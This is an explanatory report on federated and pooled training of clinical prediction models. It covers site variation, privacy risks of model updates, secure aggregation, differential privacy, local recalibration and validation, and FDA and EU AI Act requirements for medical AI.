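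Newer studies show how much the results vary. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, used records of 22,234 people starting HIV treatment at six sites in Latin America and the Caribbean. *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular* (2026) tested models that judge from dental X-rays how a wisdom tooth lies in relation to the nerve canal in the jaw. *Med-MMFL* (2026) is a benchmark that includes chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection. The AUROCs were:

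| Task | Own records only | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of starting HIV treatment | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.762 |
| Tuberculosis within a year of starting HIV treatment | 0.831 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| Wisdom tooth and nerve canal | 0.672 | 0.757 | 0.831 |
| Chest X-rays | not given | 0.848 | 0.924 |

The federated HIV models performed almost as well as pooled ones, but little better than local ones. The two X-ray models scored about 0.07 to 0.08 lower than with pooled training. The chest X-ray score of 0.848 comes from the best of several federated methods, and the worst scored 0.712, so a consortium that chose badly would have lost far more. Large image networks may be more prone to drift, but the best federated method in the same benchmark came within one point of pooled training at outlining brain tumours, so the type of data does not fully explain the gap.

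Federated training occasionally does better than pooling. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* reports that a federated model matched a pooled one at the participating health facilities and did better at outside ones. The suggested reason is that averaging makes training noisier, which makes the model less likely to learn local details.

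*Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* concludes that its federated method recovers much of the performance of pooled training in pancreatic cancer, but both methods did poorly on its Berlin test set. The federated model's balanced accuracy there was 0.42, worse than guessing, and the pooled model's was only 0.55. The reported percentages suggest that this test set had about 32 patients, too few to rank the methods reliably.

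Federated training also cannot improve a model much when pooling the records would improve it only slightly. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), pooling records from three institutions raised the average AUROC only from 0.810 to 0.816.

### Which hospitals gain

Small hospitals usually gain most, but their results are the least certain. In Brazil, Wichmann and colleagues used data from 17,022 patients to predict death among people tested for Covid-19. Compared with local models, federated training improved the AUROC by an average of 0.06 for a neural network, 0.05 for a random forest (a collection of decision trees), and only 0.002 for logistic regression.

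Training together raised the random forest's AUROC by 0.37 at the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients. Only about 17 of them were in the test set, and the confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.09 to 0.63. At another hospital, training together lowered the neural network's AUROC by 0.09. Most hospitals could not tell whether joining had helped, because their confidence intervals included zero.

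*Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation with blood counts from 25 centres. FedMAP performed about as well as pooled training (average AUROC 0.872), and centres with the weakest local models gained most, with a correlation of −0.74 between local score and gain. Part of that correlation is probably a statistical artefact, because a centre whose local score is low by chance will appear to gain more even if the federated model is no better there than elsewhere.

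In the HIV study, Haiti supplied 13,456 of the 22,234 people but gained almost nothing from federated training on any of its tasks. It already had enough data, and its epidemic and treatment resources differed from those of the other countries. Jackson and colleagues also created artificial sites from Brazilian records and made them increasingly different. When the differences were very large, single-site models outperformed federated ones.

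### Few projects leave the laboratory

In most published studies, one research team already has all the data and divides them among simulated hospitals. *Federated Learning for Privacy-Preserving Medical AI* (2026) notes that most work on medical images is done this way. The HIV study was also a simulation. Simulations are a fair way to compare algorithms, but they leave out the work of getting through hospital firewalls and legal review.

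*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) cites a review of 612 studies, only 5.2% of which concerned clinical applications in practice. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite a different review of 107 studies, ten of which reported deployment in real clinical settings. These figures overstate how often federated models reach patients, because "deployment" can mean that hospitals trained a model over a live network, not that doctors use it.

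Hospitals that install the software do not always train models with it. In Germany, a radiology network called RACOON installed a shared platform at all 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training involved six of them and 582 CT scans. CODA, a Canadian platform, covers 1.09 million patients at eight hospitals. It has run statistical analyses on real records, but its federated learning demonstration used simulated sites.

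Garcia-Dias and colleagues built a platform, FLIP, to avoid repeating the setup for each project. They used it to train and test chest X-ray models across one site in Britain and one in Thailand. The X-rays were synthetic, so the trial did not need formal ethics review, which is often one of the slowest steps. The trial therefore shows that the software works across borders, but it does not measure how long a project with real patients would take.

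Hospitals also need software that someone will maintain. Garcia-Dias and colleagues checked eight federated learning packages in September 2026 and judged that four were no longer viable open-source projects. Two of those four were among the most popular on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### What model updates can reveal

Keeping records inside a hospital does not guarantee privacy, because the parameters it sends out depend on its patients. A very small update can reveal a patient exactly. Suppose a hospital trains a logistic regression on one patient, aged 83 with a creatinine of 2.1, who died after the model had predicted a 60% risk. The prediction error is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The training algorithm calculates a slope for each parameter:

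- for the intercept, −0.4
- for age, −0.4 × 83 = −33.2
- for creatinine, −0.4 × 2.1 = −0.84

Anyone who obtains these three numbers can divide the last two by the first to recover the patient's age and creatinine. An update based on thousands of patients mixes their values, so they are much harder to recover. But attackers have other methods, and Dayan and colleagues warn that these might even reconstruct training images from updates. The finished model also poses a privacy risk, since the 2026 *Nature* study of medical AI could link some patients to a model with near certainty.

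Secure aggregation hides each hospital's update from the server. Every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With the three hospitals from the first example, and secret numbers of 700 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 900 for B and C, the server receives:

| Hospital | Patients × parameter | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 + 700 + 250 = 5,950 |
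| B | 2,400 | 2,400 − 700 + 900 = 2,600 |
| C | 1,200 | 1,200 − 250 − 900 = 50 |
| Total | 8,600 | 8,600 |

The secret numbers cancel out, so the server still gets the right average, 8,600 / 14,000 = 0.61. Real systems use much larger random numbers, so that a masked update reveals nothing by itself.

Secure aggregation has limits. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total and recover the other's. The server also cannot inspect individual updates, so a hospital with faulty labels is harder to find. Secure aggregation also doesn't stop someone from using the finished model to infer whose records were in the training data.

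Homomorphic encryption is an alternative that lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. It can slow training about fifteenfold, according to *Putting the I in AML*, a review of AI in leukaemia.

Real projects have relied heavily on trust. Wichmann and colleagues assumed that the server and all the hospitals were honest. The brain tumour project encrypted its connections and used protected hardware, but Pati and colleagues describe its members as a network of trusted sites. Zhang and colleagues enforced strict rules on who could send what and when, but did not test whether an attacker could extract patient data.

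### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits how much any one patient can affect the finished model. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one patient, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. A small ε means that training would probably have produced much the same model if any one patient's records had been left out. ε is called a budget because each use of the data uses up some of it. Under the simplest accounting rule, training two models with ε = 1 on the same records uses a total of 2.

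The budget limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker starts with a 50% belief that someone was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that belief to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

| ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But a hospital told that a model is "differentially private" should ask for the value of ε, because at ε = 8 the formal guarantee is weak.

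The usual method caps each patient's effect on a training step and then adds random noise. This can harm small groups. Suppose the cap is 1 and the noise is typically about 20. If 2,000 patients from a large group all push a parameter the same way, their combined effect can reach 2,000, far more than the noise. Twenty patients from a small group can contribute at most 20, about the same as the noise. The cap also reduces the influence of unusual patients most, because the model tends to make its largest errors on them.

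The accuracy lost to differential privacy varies. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained models on 193,311 chest X-rays, and average AUROC fell from about 0.90 without differential privacy to 0.87 with it, at ε just under 8. The private models mostly did not increase discrimination by age or sex, but there were signs that difficult diagnoses and some subgroups lost more accuracy. In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2021) found steeper losses in models that predicted deaths and read X-rays, and large demographic groups disproportionately influenced the private models' predictions.

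Many federated studies report too little about privacy to show how well they protected patient data. Diniz and colleagues found that researchers reported privacy protections rarely and inconsistently, and that adding noise at a level of 0.001 hardly affected performance but gave only superficial protection. EXAM performed about as well when hospitals shared only 25% of their parameter updates. Sharing fewer updates reduces what an attacker can see, but without added noise it gives no privacy guarantee that can be measured by ε.

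### Bringing researchers to the records

Another option is a secure research environment, like those planned for the European Health Data Space, where approved researchers analyse records without receiving a copy. OpenSAFELY is one of the strictest examples. A team at the University of Oxford and its partners set it up in 2020 to study Covid-19. It covers the GP records of most people in England, and these stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for GPs. Researchers write their programs using made-up records, and OpenSAFELY then runs the programs on the real ones. Trained staff check the results before releasing them, and a public log shows which programs have run.

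When one environment holds many hospitals' records, researchers can train a model on all of them at once and avoid the drift between separate copies of the model. But someone must first have the right to assemble the records, and that right was disputed in the case of Foresight.

This approach suits statistics better than large AI models. A person can check a table for small numbers that might identify someone, but cannot tell by reading millions of model parameters whether they contain a patient's details. An environment that releases trained models therefore also needs privacy tests or differential privacy, as a federated network does.

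### Synthetic records

Synthetic records describe artificial patients and are generated by a model trained on real records. A hospital may be more willing to release them because none corresponds directly to a real patient. They are useful for writing and testing software, and the FLIP trial used its synthetic X-rays for this purpose.

Synthetic records cannot supply information that the source data lack. In the earlier example where few people consented, the dataset had 630 patients from group A and 15 from group B. A generator that copies those proportions would include about 230 members of B among 10,000 synthetic patients. A developer could generate 3,000 instead, but they would all be variations on the same 15 people. If none of the 15 had a certain complication, the synthetic records could not show how often it occurs in group B.

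Synthetic records can also expose real patients. A generator may reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly. If developers use differential privacy to prevent this, the added noise weakens the rare patterns that made the record worth including. *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2022) reports tests of several generators, whose records either failed to prevent privacy attacks or lost much of their usefulness.

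### Contracts, formats and hospitals that cannot take part

Training a model on records is still secondary use, even if the records never leave the hospital, so each hospital needs a legal basis, a contract and any required ethics approval. On the FLIP platform, each institution decides whether to join each project, and an outside contractor reviewed the software's security before the Thai site installed it. According to *Putting the I in AML*, sending model updates across borders also raises unsettled questions under the GDPR.

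Hospitals must also record the same things in the same way. In the brain tumour project, every site had to process its scans and outline tumours according to a shared protocol. Pati and colleagues describe interviews with security officers, network tests, training sessions, and many emails and calls. If one hospital records creatinine in different units from the rest, federated averaging will combine the resulting parameters without correcting the mistake. The mistake may also be harder to spot than in a pooled dataset, where an analyst could compare the columns. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) lists debugging, monitoring and restoring an earlier version of the model among the tasks that become harder when training is spread across institutions.

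Each hospital also needs suitable computers and staff to run them. Of the brain tumour sites that answered a survey, 88% had used a dedicated workstation. Scott (2026) warns in *Navigating the European Union's AI and health data framework* that federated work is slower and more demanding than using a global pool, and that the expertise it requires could keep smaller firms out. A small rural hospital may face the same barrier, although its patients' data could be the most useful for training the model.

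Some hospitals cannot take part because they lack data on the outcome the model is meant to predict. Jackson and colleagues wanted to predict cancers linked to AIDS, but the three sites in Haiti and Honduras did not routinely collect cancer data. The researchers had to leave out those sites, which together had nearly two-thirds of the people in the study.

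## How can a hospital adapt and check a model for its own patients?

Whether a model came from a vendor, a pooled dataset or a federated network, a hospital can test it on its own patients before doctors rely on it, and can often correct the faults it finds. The simplest correction requires little more than the local rate of the disease, while retraining can require records from thousands of patients.

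### One general model or proof at each site

Many medical journals expect developers to show that a model works at hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that this can be the wrong demand. In their invented example, a large referral hospital builds a model that predicts who will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and it helps staff prevent outbreaks. A rural partner hospital adopts the model and gets poor results because it lacks the first hospital's programme to control antibiotic use. The model's failure at the rural hospital is no reason for the first hospital to stop using it.

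Local habits can also help a model make predictions. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death is partly predicting what doctors and families will decide. Removing everything specific to a hospital would make such a model less accurate at that hospital. Futoma and colleagues still want general models for some purposes, such as finding the biological causes of a disease, where the type of measuring device should make no difference.

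In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. They question how a model for predicting readmission could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much patients and care differ. One of them, Nigam Shah, accepts in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022) that a model based on biology alone should work the same for everyone. But few models are based on biology alone. Even a model given only an X-ray can detect the make of the machine, as the pneumonia networks did.

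The best evidence for testing a model locally is how much results vary between places. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of one Covid-19 model on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The 95% prediction interval for the model's AUROC at a new site ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might see about a quarter as many deaths as the model predicted or almost twice as many.

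Relying on each hospital to test a model on its own patients has two drawbacks. It places the work on every hospital, including small ones with no data scientists and few cases. It can also hide a poor model. Suppose a model catches only 60% of cases, and 100 hospitals each test it on 20 cases. By chance alone, about five of them will find that it catches 80% or more. If each hospital sees only its own result, those five will think they have bought a good model, and the vendor can quote their results in its advertising.

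A model can also pass a properly run local test for the wrong reasons. In a case that Futoma and colleagues cite, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned to predict low risk for these patients would look accurate on the hospital's own records, but it would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide who could do without intensive treatment.

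A hospital therefore needs results from many hospitals to judge whether a model is worth considering and how much its performance varies, and a test on its own patients to check whether the model works for them. Futoma and colleagues also suggest that hospitals share their methods for preparing data and for training and testing models, even when the finished model does not transfer.

### Running the model silently

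In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its output. The hospital records each prediction, waits for the outcome and compares the two. The hospital can often test the model on past records first, which is faster, but a silent trial also shows what happens when a laboratory result arrives late or a nurse has not yet filled in a form. Before agreeing to answer the model's alarms, staff can count how many they would have received on each shift.

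Because nobody acts on the predictions, the trial also prevents treatment prompted by a correct alarm from making that alarm look false. For the same reason, it cannot show whether doctors would respond to the alarms or whether patients would benefit. It also would not reveal the asthma error.

How long the trial takes depends on how common the outcome is. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, usually those with the outcome. A hospital that uses a model on 300 patients a month, 5% of whom have the outcome, would reach 100 cases in about seven months. If only 2% have it, reaching 100 would take nearly a year and a half.

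### Setting a new threshold

Changing the alarm threshold is the easiest adjustment, because the hospital needs only the model's scores and outcomes for some local patients. It doesn't need the vendor's training data or access to the model's internals.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested this at four English hospital trusts. Each trust trained a neural network to detect Covid-19 in emergency patients from their health records, with a threshold meant to catch 85% of cases. The researchers then moved each network to the other three trusts, first unchanged, then with a threshold set on local data, and finally after fine-tuning (further training on local records). The average share of cases caught was:

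| Trust using the model | Unchanged | New threshold | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 81% |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 86% |

At Portsmouth and Birmingham, a new threshold recovered most or all of the lost sensitivity, at the price of more false alarms.

A threshold set on very few cases is unreliable. If a hospital has 20 cases and chooses the threshold that catches 17 of them, the sensitivity for future patients could plausibly be from 62% to 97%. If the threshold catches 85 of 100 cases, the range narrows to 76% to 91%.

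### Recalibration when the disease is rarer

A new alarm threshold changes which patients trigger an alarm but not their predicted risks. If doctors read those risks or discuss them with patients, the hospital also needs to recalibrate the model, which means adjusting the predicted risks to match local outcome rates.

By Bayes' rule, prevalence shift multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor: the overall odds at the new hospital divided by those at the training hospital. With π for the share of patients who have the disease,

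new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

Suppose 20% of patients had the disease at the training hospital and 2% have it at the new one. The overall odds fall from 1:4 to 1:49, so every patient's odds are multiplied by (1/49) / (1/4) = 0.082. A predicted risk of 30% means odds of 0.429. Multiplying by 0.082 gives 0.035, which is a risk of 0.035 / 1.035 = 3.4%. Other predictions change as follows:

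| Model's original prediction | Recalibrated risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 42.4% |

If doctors act at a 10% risk, a patient at the new hospital now needs an original prediction of about 58% to reach that threshold.

On the logit scale, the correction adds the same number, log(0.082) = −2.5, to every prediction. This changes the calibration intercept and leaves the slope at 1. The hospital needs to know only the old and new disease rates, but both must use the same definition of the disease. If the training data included extra cases, the old rate is the rate in those data, not the rate at the hospitals that supplied them.

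Hospitals rarely differ in prevalence alone. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at other centres. If only prevalence differed, a 30% risk at a cancer centre would correspond to 12% at another centre. But the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. A difference in prevalence alone would have left each model's AUROC unchanged, so the patients themselves must have differed too. Van Calster and colleagues suggest, as one partial solution, giving the model the type of centre as an input.

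Recalibration also goes out of date. EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 its average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. A correction fitted to the 2001 averages would have lowered the 2011 average only to about 5.6%, still twice the actual rate. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those years.

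### Why this fails under concept shift

An example with a single warning sign, such as a raised blood marker, shows the limits of recalibration. At the training hospital, 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The sign appears in 120 of those 200 and in 280 of the other 800, so a patient with the sign has a risk of 120 / 400 = 30%. At the new hospital, 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease:

| | Only prevalence has changed | The sign's meaning has changed too |
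|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease who have the sign | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Other patients who have the sign | 343 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| True risk for a patient with the sign | 12 / 355 = 3.4% | 12 / 61 = 20% |
| Recalibrated prediction | 3.4% | 3.4% |

In the right-hand column, the new hospital might use a more specific test that rarely gives a false positive. The disease is as rare as in the middle column, so the formula gives the same answer, but the true risk is almost six times higher.

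Adjusting only the intercept does not solve this problem, even if the analyst uses local outcomes instead of the formula. The average prediction then matches the true rate of 2%, but patients with the sign get a predicted risk of 4.9% when their true risk is 20%, and those without it get 1.8% when theirs is 0.9%. A hospital that checked only the average would think the model was well calibrated. Adjusting the slope as well would fix this example, because two numbers are enough to match two groups of patients. But a real model has dozens of inputs, and if some have become more informative and others less, no single intercept and slope can correct them all.

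This may be why a simple correction sometimes works poorly. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of skin cancer models, found that calibration drifted between groups of patients and that correcting it with a single local parameter was unreliable.

### Fine-tuning and full retraining

If a model ranks local patients poorly, neither a new threshold nor this kind of recalibration will help, because both leave the order of patients unchanged. The hospital can instead fine-tune the model on data from its own patients, holding some patients back for testing. Unlike a new threshold, fine-tuning requires access to the model's parameters, which a vendor may not give.

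In the Covid-19 study, fine-tuning improved the ranking at all four trusts, but only slightly. The average AUROCs were:

| Trust using the model | Outside model, unchanged | Outside model, fine-tuned | Model trained only on local records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

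The three larger trusts each had more than 10,000 patients and did best with their own models. Bedfordshire had 1,177 patients and did best by adapting a model built elsewhere, though its confidence intervals are wide enough that this could be chance. The pattern fits the intensive care results from Londschien and colleagues, in which records from other hospitals stopped helping once a hospital had enough patients of its own.

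Fine-tuning may be more practical for models built from decision trees than Yang and colleagues think. They used a neural network partly because tree models usually need the whole dataset at once, which they believe makes fine-tuning impractical. But Cao's veterans' kidney model was made of decision trees, and further training on Michigan records improved its performance there.

Full retraining discards the old parameters and learns new ones from local patients. It can correct for local differences in measurements and care, as it did for Pacmed Critical in Leiden, but it needs the most data. A hospital with limited data may do better with a simple model. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares data from a European hospital with MIMIC-IV and reports that simpler models trained only on local data often outperformed complex ones trained elsewhere.

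### How many local cases are enough

None of these studies varied the number of local cases step by step for every kind of adjustment, so a hospital cannot look up one figure. Statistics gives a rough lower limit for recalibration. When an outcome is rare, the standard error of the calibration intercept is about

1 / √(number of local cases)

With 25 cases, the standard error is 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval for the correction to the odds runs from about a third below the estimate to about half above it. With 100 cases, the interval extends about 20% in either direction, and with 200, about 15%. At a disease rate of 2%, a hospital would need about 5,000 patients to get 100 cases. Estimating a slope as well requires more cases.

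Fine-tuning adjusts many more parameters and generally needs data from even more patients, though Youssef and colleagues argue that even a small amount of data from a short silent trial can be valuable. Many small hospitals would take years to collect the 35,000 encounters Epic recommends for tuning its sepsis model.

Some methods adapt a model using local records whose outcomes are unknown. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare*, train a network to predict outcomes at the first hospital and penalise it when its internal summaries of patients differ between the two hospitals. Their method predicted better than most similar methods on two collections of health records. It assumes that the hospitals differ only by covariate shift, which nobody can check without local outcomes. It also needs both hospitals' records together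 during training, which brings back the problem of sharing them.

### What the FDA asks of developers

Even a statistically simple adjustment can be difficult for a company that sells the model as a medical device. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises such devices. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after sale, companies generally lock a model once it is authorised, and any later change needs controlled testing and regulatory assessment.

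A predetermined change control plan makes some updates easier. The company describes future changes when it first applies, and if the FDA agrees, it can make them later without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* lists the three parts of a plan:

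- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making and testing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

The guidance allows changes that differ between hospitals, so a company could ask in advance for permission to tune its model at each site. It would have to specify how much local data it needs and what result would stop the update. A plan does not allow a model to keep learning on its own, gain a new medical use or be replaced without limit.

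Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a scarring disease of the lungs, shows how a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update that had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers never used the same patient's data for both training and testing, and they checked that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups. These safeguards are sensible, but they were applied to one new version for every customer and do not show that it works at any particular hospital.

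Hospitals also need to know when an update has changed the model they tested. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the FDA recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how the company will inform users. A hospital could use this summary to decide when to repeat its own validation.

The FDA does less to monitor performance after a device is sold. Its 2025 draft guidance discusses plans for monitoring data drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, and in September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Its existing database of adverse events is poorly suited to detecting gradual decline, because a model's sensitivity can slip from 80% to 70% over two years without causing any single incident that must be reported. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health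 tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 10 of the EU AI Act will regulate training data more directly. It requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. A developer who trains only on Boston patients and sells to rural clinics in Romania would have to explain why those data are suitable.

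According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device will automatically count as high-risk if it needs an independent assessment under EU device law, as the vast majority do.

The rule does not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an enacted part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which could matter for public hospitals. The exemption gives companies a reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when its accuracy has declined.

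Updating a model can also be costly, because the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes an exception for changes that the developer defined in advance, but the law does not say how detailed that definition must be. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system itself can take on the developer's legal duties, which may discourage it from fine-tuning a model it has bought. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and costs of reassessment already lead many companies to sell models that never change. The reform would add change control plans to EU device law, but they would cover only changes that a company can foresee.

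These duties may change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing reports that the European Commission's December 2025 proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

### Meeting the duty when data are hard to obtain

The law requires representative data, but privacy rules and hospital policies make them difficult to collect. Leal, Kohan and Yap (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness*, conclude that developers' legal duties are taking effect before the data access, technical standards and qualified assessors they need are in place. Roche and Philips, which would have to comply, funded the report, but official dates support its conclusion. The European Health Data Space will open most health records to approved developers in March 2029, seven months after Article 10 starts to apply to medical devices. The European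 Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others are still in development, so developers have little official guidance on how representative their data must be.

Developers can reduce the task by narrowing the intended purpose. Article 10 requires data to suit the patients and places a system is intended for, so a company with records from three Dutch teaching hospitals could sell its model only for adult intensive care at similar hospitals. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a system trained and tested on data reflecting its intended setting should be presumed to meet this part of the requirement (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 122*). Narrowing the purpose is honest and practical, but it would leave hospitals that supply no data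 with fewer products to choose from.

A developer can also send the model to the hospital, which runs it silently on its own records and returns only totals, such as the number of alarms, the share that were correct and the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk. The hospital still needs an analyst and a legal basis for the test, but no patient's record leaves the hospital. The Act counts testing data as well as training data, so tests at ten varied hospitals could fill some of the gaps in a narrower training set. Another recital, also reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that the demand for complete data should not prevent developers from using privacy-preserving techniques, and allows them to have certified outside services verify their data.

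Checking for bias often requires sensitive details such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments let developers, and now also hospitals that use high-risk systems, process these details to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. This doesn't help when nobody recorded the details, as for nearly half of the patients in the Moorfields eye dataset.

### 1,357 authorised devices and three tests on patient outcomes

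Even a model that predicts accurately at a hospital may not improve anyone's health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They searched a trial registry and a database of medical articles, and according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, they found:

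| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| A registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A test on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and only three of those had a registered trial. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that those three tests had modest numbers of patients and limited geographic diversity.

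The other 1,354 devices may still be useful. The search would miss unregistered trials and trials that did not name the device, and companies may have submitted test results to the FDA that the public cannot see. A tool that measures tumour volume may also need an accuracy test more than a trial that counts deaths. But the FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, so clearance does not show that they benefit patients. This also matters outside the United States, because other countries have often accepted AI devices because the FDA had approved them.

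Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that a buyer should ask the vendor for the trial's registration number and main outcome, and should also ask whether the validation patients resemble the buyer's own and who was excluded. The last question matters because a third of the radiology trials left out pregnant women, and nearly all left out children.

The researchers propose testing new devices in prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and in trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. About three-quarters of existing trials have fewer than 500. The proposed minimums may be enough for a common condition, but if 2% of patients have the outcome, a study of 500 would include about ten cases. Van Calster and colleagues cite 100 to 200 cases for validating a model, so a minimum number of cases would be a better rule than a minimum number of patients.

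### Which hospitals test their models

American hospitals that can afford local testing are more likely to do it. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the vendor of their record system. Of those, 61% said they had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had checked it for bias. This suggests that about a quarter of all American hospitals were using predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally.

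Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. The hospitals reported their own testing, and a "yes" could mean anything from a careful silent trial to a quick look at one month's alarms. The survey is three years old, and practice may have improved since.

The hospitals that test models least may have particular reason to do so, because their patients are often missing from the training data. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021) warn in *Generalisability through local validation* that repeatedly leaving out data-poor regions could perpetuate global health inequity. Requiring hospitals to test locally would not help much by itself, because a small hospital with 20 cases a year would need five to ten years to collect the 100 to 200 cases needed for a sound validation. By then, both the model and the patients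 would have changed. Several similar hospitals could reach that number in a year or two by running the same test and combining their totals, without exchanging patient records.
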